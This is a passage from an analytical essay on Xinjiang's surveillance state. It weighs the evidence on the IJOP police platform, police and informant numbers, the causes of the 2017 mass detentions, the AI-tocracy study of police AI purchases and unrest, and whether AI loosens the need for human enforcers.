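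The Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker took from police computers in two counties, include personal data on nearly everyone in Konasheher county, Kashgar prefecture. From these data, Zenz calculates that more than 12 per cent of the county's ethnic minority adults were in a camp, detention centre or prison in 2017 and 2018. The files also link the IJOP platform to particular cases. Information Age's *Hacker sheds new light on Xinjiang prison camps* quotes Zenz on a woman whose detention an IJOP notification had "recommended" because she had some connection to an existing police case.

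Zenz told PBS in *Hacked Chinese government files gives new insights on the mass detention* that the campaign had been "snowballing" as the police kept looking for more links and took in relatives and associates. The IJOP app's rules would have encouraged this. Being related to somebody newly detained for endangering security was one ground for a mission, so each such detention could create new suspects.

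Even so, Zenz gives a political rather than technical explanation for the mass internment, attributing it to leaders whose fear of Uyghurs had grown into paranoia. In the same speech of May 2017, Chen said that detainees could not be released because problems would appear as soon as they got out. This reasoning applied to detainees in general, so data about any one of them would not have rebutted it.

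### Whether to call it AI

James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who helped authenticate the China Cables, told ICIJ that the IJOP substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgment. The files support this only in part. Officials approved most of the names the platform produced, but they also worked to quotas and detained people for their own reasons. As for the artificial intelligence, the known selection methods are mostly rules, counts and lists. By contrast with Mulvenon, Maya Wang, who wrote the study of the app, used the 2020 statement on the Aksu list to call such platforms "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for vast repression.

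Darren Byler, who studied the Urumqi files for The Intercept, holds a view between the two. He saw signs that the use of machine learning was growing, especially in face scans, although news reports had described the police systems as rudimentary and heavily dependent on human informants. He also pointed to the rising number of IJOP notifications in 2018 and 2019. The face scans are AI by any current definition. The notifications are weaker evidence, because a platform can send more orders without getting better at choosing whom to investigate.

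On the evidence so far, "AI" is a misleading name for how the platform chose people to detain. Programs that follow hand-written rules once counted as AI, but most people now understand the word differently, and Amodei certainly doesn't mean such programs when he forecasts much stronger surveillance.

A platform can be useless at recognising terrorists and still be very good at finding people. Wang's remark about a fig leaf is therefore compatible with the claim, made in the same statement, that technology was "turbocharging" the repression. Computers made possible at least two jobs that neighbourhood informants could not have done. By combining citizenship and visa records, the IJOP identified 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas, and found that 75 of them were in China. Another bulletin ordered officials to screen almost 2 million users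 of a single file-sharing app.

EFF, an American digital-rights group, concluded that the surveillance in Xinjiang was real after a researcher found an unprotected database that tracked 2.6 million people there. Some observers, including EFF, had raised the possibility that the surveillance was largely for show, or "security theater." Leaving the database unprotected was still a sign that its operators were not very competent.

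Crude methods may even have suited the government, which could tolerate many false alarms if it wanted the whole population to be afraid. Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness of the investigations was part of how state terror works, because people never know when they are "not OK".

These tools were weak, and stronger ones seem more worrying because they could find people these missed. The hash search could only match files already on its list, whereas better software might interpret a new recording or a private joke. The number of people detained is less convincing as evidence of what stronger AI would do, since orders and quotas from above could have filled the camps with worse software too. The case also doesn't show that AI can find dissenters before they organise, which the argument for permanent totalitarianism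 requires. The platform mostly found religious practice, foreign contacts and irregular paperwork, and the files don't show how many of those people would ever have opposed the government.

The leaked records stop in 2018 or 2019, before large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came into wide use. The Urumqi police had collected close to 11 million text messages in under two years. A language model could process all of them, but the records are too old to show whether the police now use one to do so.

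The police software and leaked records do show that the authorities wanted something better than the rules of 2017. That year CETC, the contractor behind the IJOP, set up a laboratory in Urumqi with the police. The laboratory gave grants to 16 researchers, and Human Rights Watch took the list of topics as a sign that the police hoped to predict people's behaviour from phone and checkpoint data. According to a January 2020 procurement document that Human Rights Watch found, CETC also built an IJOP for 281 million yuan (about $43 million) in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with a large Hui Muslim population. It is unclear how the police there use it.

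## What field studies and statistics show about officials, policy and technology

Surveillance in Xinjiang required many people. In a 2018 article for Human Rights Watch, Maya Wang describes the "Becoming Family" programme, which mobilised 1.1 million officials to live with Muslim families, watch them and indoctrinate them. That is roughly one official for every 12 of the region's about 13 million Muslims. An earlier campaign, begun in 2014, had already sent some 200,000 party and state officials to villages to visit households and report on them.

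Wang thinks China's mass surveillance is "more fearsome in theory than in practice". The basic data was patchy, and different companies had built systems that did not work together. Yang (2019) reported in *The role of AI in China's crackdown on Uighurs* that AI helped with data entry, for example through facial-recognition cameras. But local officials still supplied much of the data, and they described working from early morning until midnight, with hardly any holiday, to keep the records current.

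Some officials did not do all the monitoring they reported. One woman who was supposed to be under house arrest told Human Rights Watch that her minders photographed her doing various things around the house, went home, and later sent the pictures to their superiors as if they had taken them on different days. A platform that receives reports like these stores false data, however good its software is.

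### Police, grid workers and informants

Xinjiang does not publish its police numbers, so Zenz and Leibold (2019) used job advertisements in *Securitizing Xinjiang*. Zenz (2018) gave excerpts from the study to a subcommittee of the US Congress. In Chen Quanguo's first twelve months as party secretary, the region advertised 100,680 security jobs, 13 times the yearly average for 2009 to 2015. About 86 per cent were for assistant police, who needed little education. They patrolled, staffed checkpoints, watched camera feeds and searched phones.

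Zenz and Leibold estimate that by 2017 Xinjiang had 478 police per 100,000 residents, against 212 in China as a whole. East Germany had about 453 in 1989, excluding the Stasi, its secret police. The Xinjiang figure is rough because Zenz and Leibold assume that the authorities filled three-quarters of the jobs they advertised. The national figure looks a little high, because the 2.6 million officers it is based on come to about 190 per 100,000 in a country of nearly 1.4 billion. If so, the gap was wider than the study reports.

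At the same time, yearly investment in the region's information technology grew from 5.1 billion yuan in 2013 to 13.6 billion in 2016. By then Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras, with 1,000 staff to monitor them around the clock. An estimated 86,000 people also worked on the city's neighbourhood grid. Zenz and Leibold conclude that official accounts exaggerate what digital policing could do.

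Darren Byler's 26 months of fieldwork in Xinjiang and Kazakhstan give a closer view of how people and machines worked together. His interviewees included 15 former detainees, about 50 relatives of detainees, and 15 people who had worked in camps, prisons or surveillance. In *AI Concerns for Personal Freedoms and Government Misuse*, slides for a talk to New Mexico's state legislature, Byler counts 60,000 grid workers, about 30,000 regular police and 1.1 million "volunteers". The grid workers and regular police add up to about 90,000, not far from Zenz and Leibold's total of 113,000 police.

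According to Byler, state workers began ranking Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in spring 2017 by ten criteria, including praying daily, having a passport, being unemployed and being Uyghur. Gulzira Auelkhan, a former detainee, said that machines at the entrance to the factory where she later worked scanned her face and identity card. Guards still searched the workers' bodies and phones when they arrived, at midday and when they left, she said, in case someone had taken a sewing needle.

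*The Sentinel State* (2024), by the political scientist Minxin Pei, finds a similar reliance on people in the rest of China, where it describes surveillance as above all labour-intensive. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that between 0.7 and 1.1 per cent of the population, or roughly 10 to 15 million people, are informants of the most general kind. He told WBUR, in *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024), that informants deliver an average of 0.4 pieces of information each, so at least 60 per cent must deliver none. His explanation is that people agree to inform because refusing is risky, and then avoid spying on their neighbours.

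In an interview with Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, Pei says surveillance technology makes the Chinese system much more powerful than the Stasi. But he says it costs money instead of saving it, partly because facial-recognition cameras need constant cleaning. Local governments, which pay about 85 per cent of the domestic security bill, are short of funds.

The system also works best against known threats. Its two main blacklists cover slightly under 1 per cent of the population, and Pei thinks another 1 per cent could overwhelm it. The people who protested against Covid lockdowns in 2022 were not on the lists, and the police found them afterwards from their phones' location data.

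Pei adds that other autocracies can buy the equipment but not an organisation like the Communist Party, whose control over jobs, licences and university places makes it possible to recruit so many informants.

### Why repression escalated in 2017

Greitens and colleagues find it puzzling that the authorities turned to mass detention when they did, because security officials had been saying that their existing strategy worked, and reported violence had fallen. They accept that earlier violence, a turn towards assimilation in ethnic policy and Chen's leadership all contributed to the long build-up. But they attribute the 2017 escalation largely to the leaders' fear that militant networks abroad would spread into Xinjiang.

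There was some basis for that fear. Between 2014 and 2016, Uyghurs made contact with Islamist militants in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, though Greitens and her co-authors put the number of cases at only a dozen or so. Estimates of the number of Uyghurs fighting in the Middle East vary widely, up to 5,000. In China, party officials came to describe extremism as a virus that could infect people without causing symptoms, and argued that the wider population therefore needed "inoculation".

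*Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?* (2020), a critique in the Made in China Journal, points out that Xi's leaked warning about terrorists trained in Syria and Afghanistan comes from speeches in April and May 2014. Xi cannot have been reacting to the reported contacts in Southeast Asia, which came later that year, or to the threats from al-Qaeda and Islamic State affiliates, which came in 2015 and 2016. A fear he already expressed in 2014 also does not explain a campaign that started three years later.

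Greitens and her co-authors say that nobody can know whether Chen devised the policy or only carried it out, because the decisions were secret. The critique's second point is that the same secrecy hides whether fear of terrorism was the leaders' real motive. The critique also questions whether counterterrorism can explain the destruction of graves or the ban on teaching Uyghur in schools. It proposes a rival explanation, cultural genocide, which it describes as an attempt to end the Uyghurs' existence as a people.

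In *The Spectre of Insecurity*, Leibold emphasizes irrational fears that the country would break apart and the leaders' conviction that accommodating ethnic minorities had failed. Byler sees the demand for resources as the underlying cause, since the region grows about 85 per cent of China's cotton and has large reserves of oil, gas and coal. These resources may explain why Beijing cares so much about Xinjiang, but they don't by themselves explain the timing, because the cotton and oil were there long before 2017.

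Chen's arrival in August 2016 best fits the timing of the policy change, although he may have been carrying out a decision made in Beijing. These writers disagree about motives, but none suggests that the police platform or any other new technology caused the change.

### Byler's version of lock-in

Byler uses the phrase "authoritarian lock-in" in both the slides and a *Handout on AI Concerns for Personal Freedoms and Government Misuse*, without crediting it to anyone else. He presents it as an objection to predictive policing, which uses data to pick out people or places for police attention before any offence is known. The objection is that authoritarian regimes use such technology to eliminate morally legitimate activities that threaten their power. Byler adds that this lock-in needs antidemocratic laws as well as the technology.

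This idea is more modest than the longtermists' lock-in because it involves no claim about how long the regime will last. But the condition about laws applies to their argument too. According to Byler, the companies that equipped Xinjiang's police borrowed tools and strategies from American surveillance firms, and the main difference is that the United States has stronger legal safeguards, though AI is outpacing them.

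"Antidemocratic laws" may be too narrow a term for what Xinjiang had. The camps bypassed the courts altogether, so the lack of any institution able to intervene mattered more than the wording of a statute. The Communist Party had controlled the courts and the legislature for decades, so cameras and databases did not create that situation.

### Whether police AI reduces unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best statistical evidence that AI helps the Chinese state keep control, in *AI-tocracy*. They collected reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They also searched about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from companies that make facial-recognition AI. For each prefecture, the level of government below the province, they compared unrest in one quarter with police purchases in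 the next.

Prefectures bought more police AI after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest, or roughly 18 events based on the paper's summary figures, was followed by a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in police AI contracts, or roughly 0.7 contracts. The estimate accounts for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes that affected the whole country.

Finding out whether the purchases worked is harder. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. The authors therefore use weather as a source of chance variation. They had a statistical method choose the weather conditions that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then estimated, in simplified form:

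Unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + controls

"AI" is the stock of contracts up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from weather conditions. If c is negative, weather that usually stirs unrest leads to less of it where the police own more AI. The table gives the range of estimates across the paper's sets of controls, and the last column is calculated from those estimates.

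| What the prefecture had bought | Effect of weather (b) | Change per extra standard deviation (c) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for the police | 0.92 to 0.95 | −0.23 to −0.27 | 25% to 29% |
| AI and cameras for the police, combined | 0.91 to 0.94 | −0.57 to −0.66 | 62% to 70% |
| AI for other public bodies | 0.94 to 0.98 | −0.04 to −0.05 | about 5%, not significant |

A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI thus reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Cameras without AI had no such effect. The third row tests whether well-run local governments bought more technology and also had fewer protests. If that explained the result, AI in hospitals and schools should have shown a similar pattern, and it did not.

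The result is plausible but not very precise. In one version of the main estimate, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Unlike the weather, the AI purchases were not random, and MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* quotes the researchers as saying they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest. The benefit also appears mainly when conditions favour protest. In average weather, an extra standard deviation of police AI is associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest.

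Beraja and colleagues also find that within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. They suggest that repression and innovation could therefore reinforce each other and entrench the regime, but say this outcome is not inevitable. Their data covers only a few years and provides no evidence about wars or succession.

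The study's main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang. It also gives no separate estimate for the region. Its authors also do not think that China's political stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)".

Facial recognition may deter people from joining a protest without predicting who will organise one. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI will remain bad at such predictions because real threats are so rare. They imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a threat. Among Xinjiang's 13 million Muslims, it would catch nearly all of the 1,300 real threats but also flag about 130,000 innocent people. A regime could flag fewer people and miss more of its opponents, or have officials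 check every alert and lose the speed that made AI attractive.

At 99.99 per cent accuracy, false alarms would fall to about 1,300, the same as the number of real threats, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Their stronger argument is that the data would never be good enough for such accuracy, because frightened people hide their opinions and officials adjust figures to please their superiors.

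Anastasopoulos and Lian also expect false alarms to provoke a backlash when they lead the state to punish innocent people. Greitens and her co-authors likewise warn that people who suffer despite being "model citizens" may decide to resist. In Xinjiang, the authorities detained so many people that a backlash had little chance to form.

### Human enforcers as a limit on repression

Xinjiang is poor evidence for Amodei's premise that the need for human enforcers limits how inhumane an autocrat can be. The authorities found enough people to carry out mass detention, and many of them belonged to the targeted groups. Zenz and Leibold found that 83 per cent of the recruits in three assistant police recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016 were Uyghurs, though the sample was small and unrepresentative.

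Recruits joined partly because the jobs paid well in a poor area, and some hoped that a uniform would protect them from persecution. Several sources told Zenz that superiors threatened to send minority officers to the camps if they tried to resign, and an assistant policeman in Kizilsu described such a threat on a legal advice website. A state that can make such threats can rely on enforcers who don't want the job.

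Some of those involved, like the minders with their photographs, were clearly reluctant or lazy. But they evaded their orders quietly, which may have spared a few people without stopping the campaign.

The number of people needed is a more convincing limit on scale. If the government watched all 1.4 billion people in China as closely as officials in "Becoming Family" watched Xinjiang's Muslims, it would need about 120 million officials, which is more than the Communist Party's almost 100 million members.

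The labour required also limits how long surveillance can stay this intense, but not how long surveillance in general can last. China's informant networks have existed for more than 70 years, but they concentrate on a small part of the population. Xinjiang's officials were working until midnight, and by 2021 many of the checkpoints and street-corner police stations had gone. This is consistent with the effort being too expensive to keep up, but also with the authorities thinking they had succeeded, with hundreds of thousands of people in prison.

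AI could loosen this limit by doing some of the work, such as watching camera feeds and going through phones, which Xinjiang gave to assistant police. Guarding a camp or living in a family's home is much harder to automate. Byler writes that "for now" the system requires an army of coerced grid workers, as well as checkpoints and camps.

There is some evidence that AI replaces police officers elsewhere in China. Beraja and colleagues find that police forces hire significantly fewer people a year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits work at desks instead of on patrol. In Xinjiang, by contrast, technology spending and police recruitment rose sharply together. Both findings can be true, because a city force that wants to prevent occasional protests may need fewer patrol officers, while a campaign to control a whole population creates new work with every name its computers produce.

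The two studies probably also count different kinds of police. The average prefecture in *AI-tocracy* hired 59 police a year, or about 20,000 nationwide. Xinjiang alone advertised nearly 98,000 police jobs in Chen's first year, mostly for assistants, so the national hiring data can hardly include many assistant police. A force could therefore appear to shrink after buying AI while hiring more of the low-paid staff who did most of the watching in Xinjiang.
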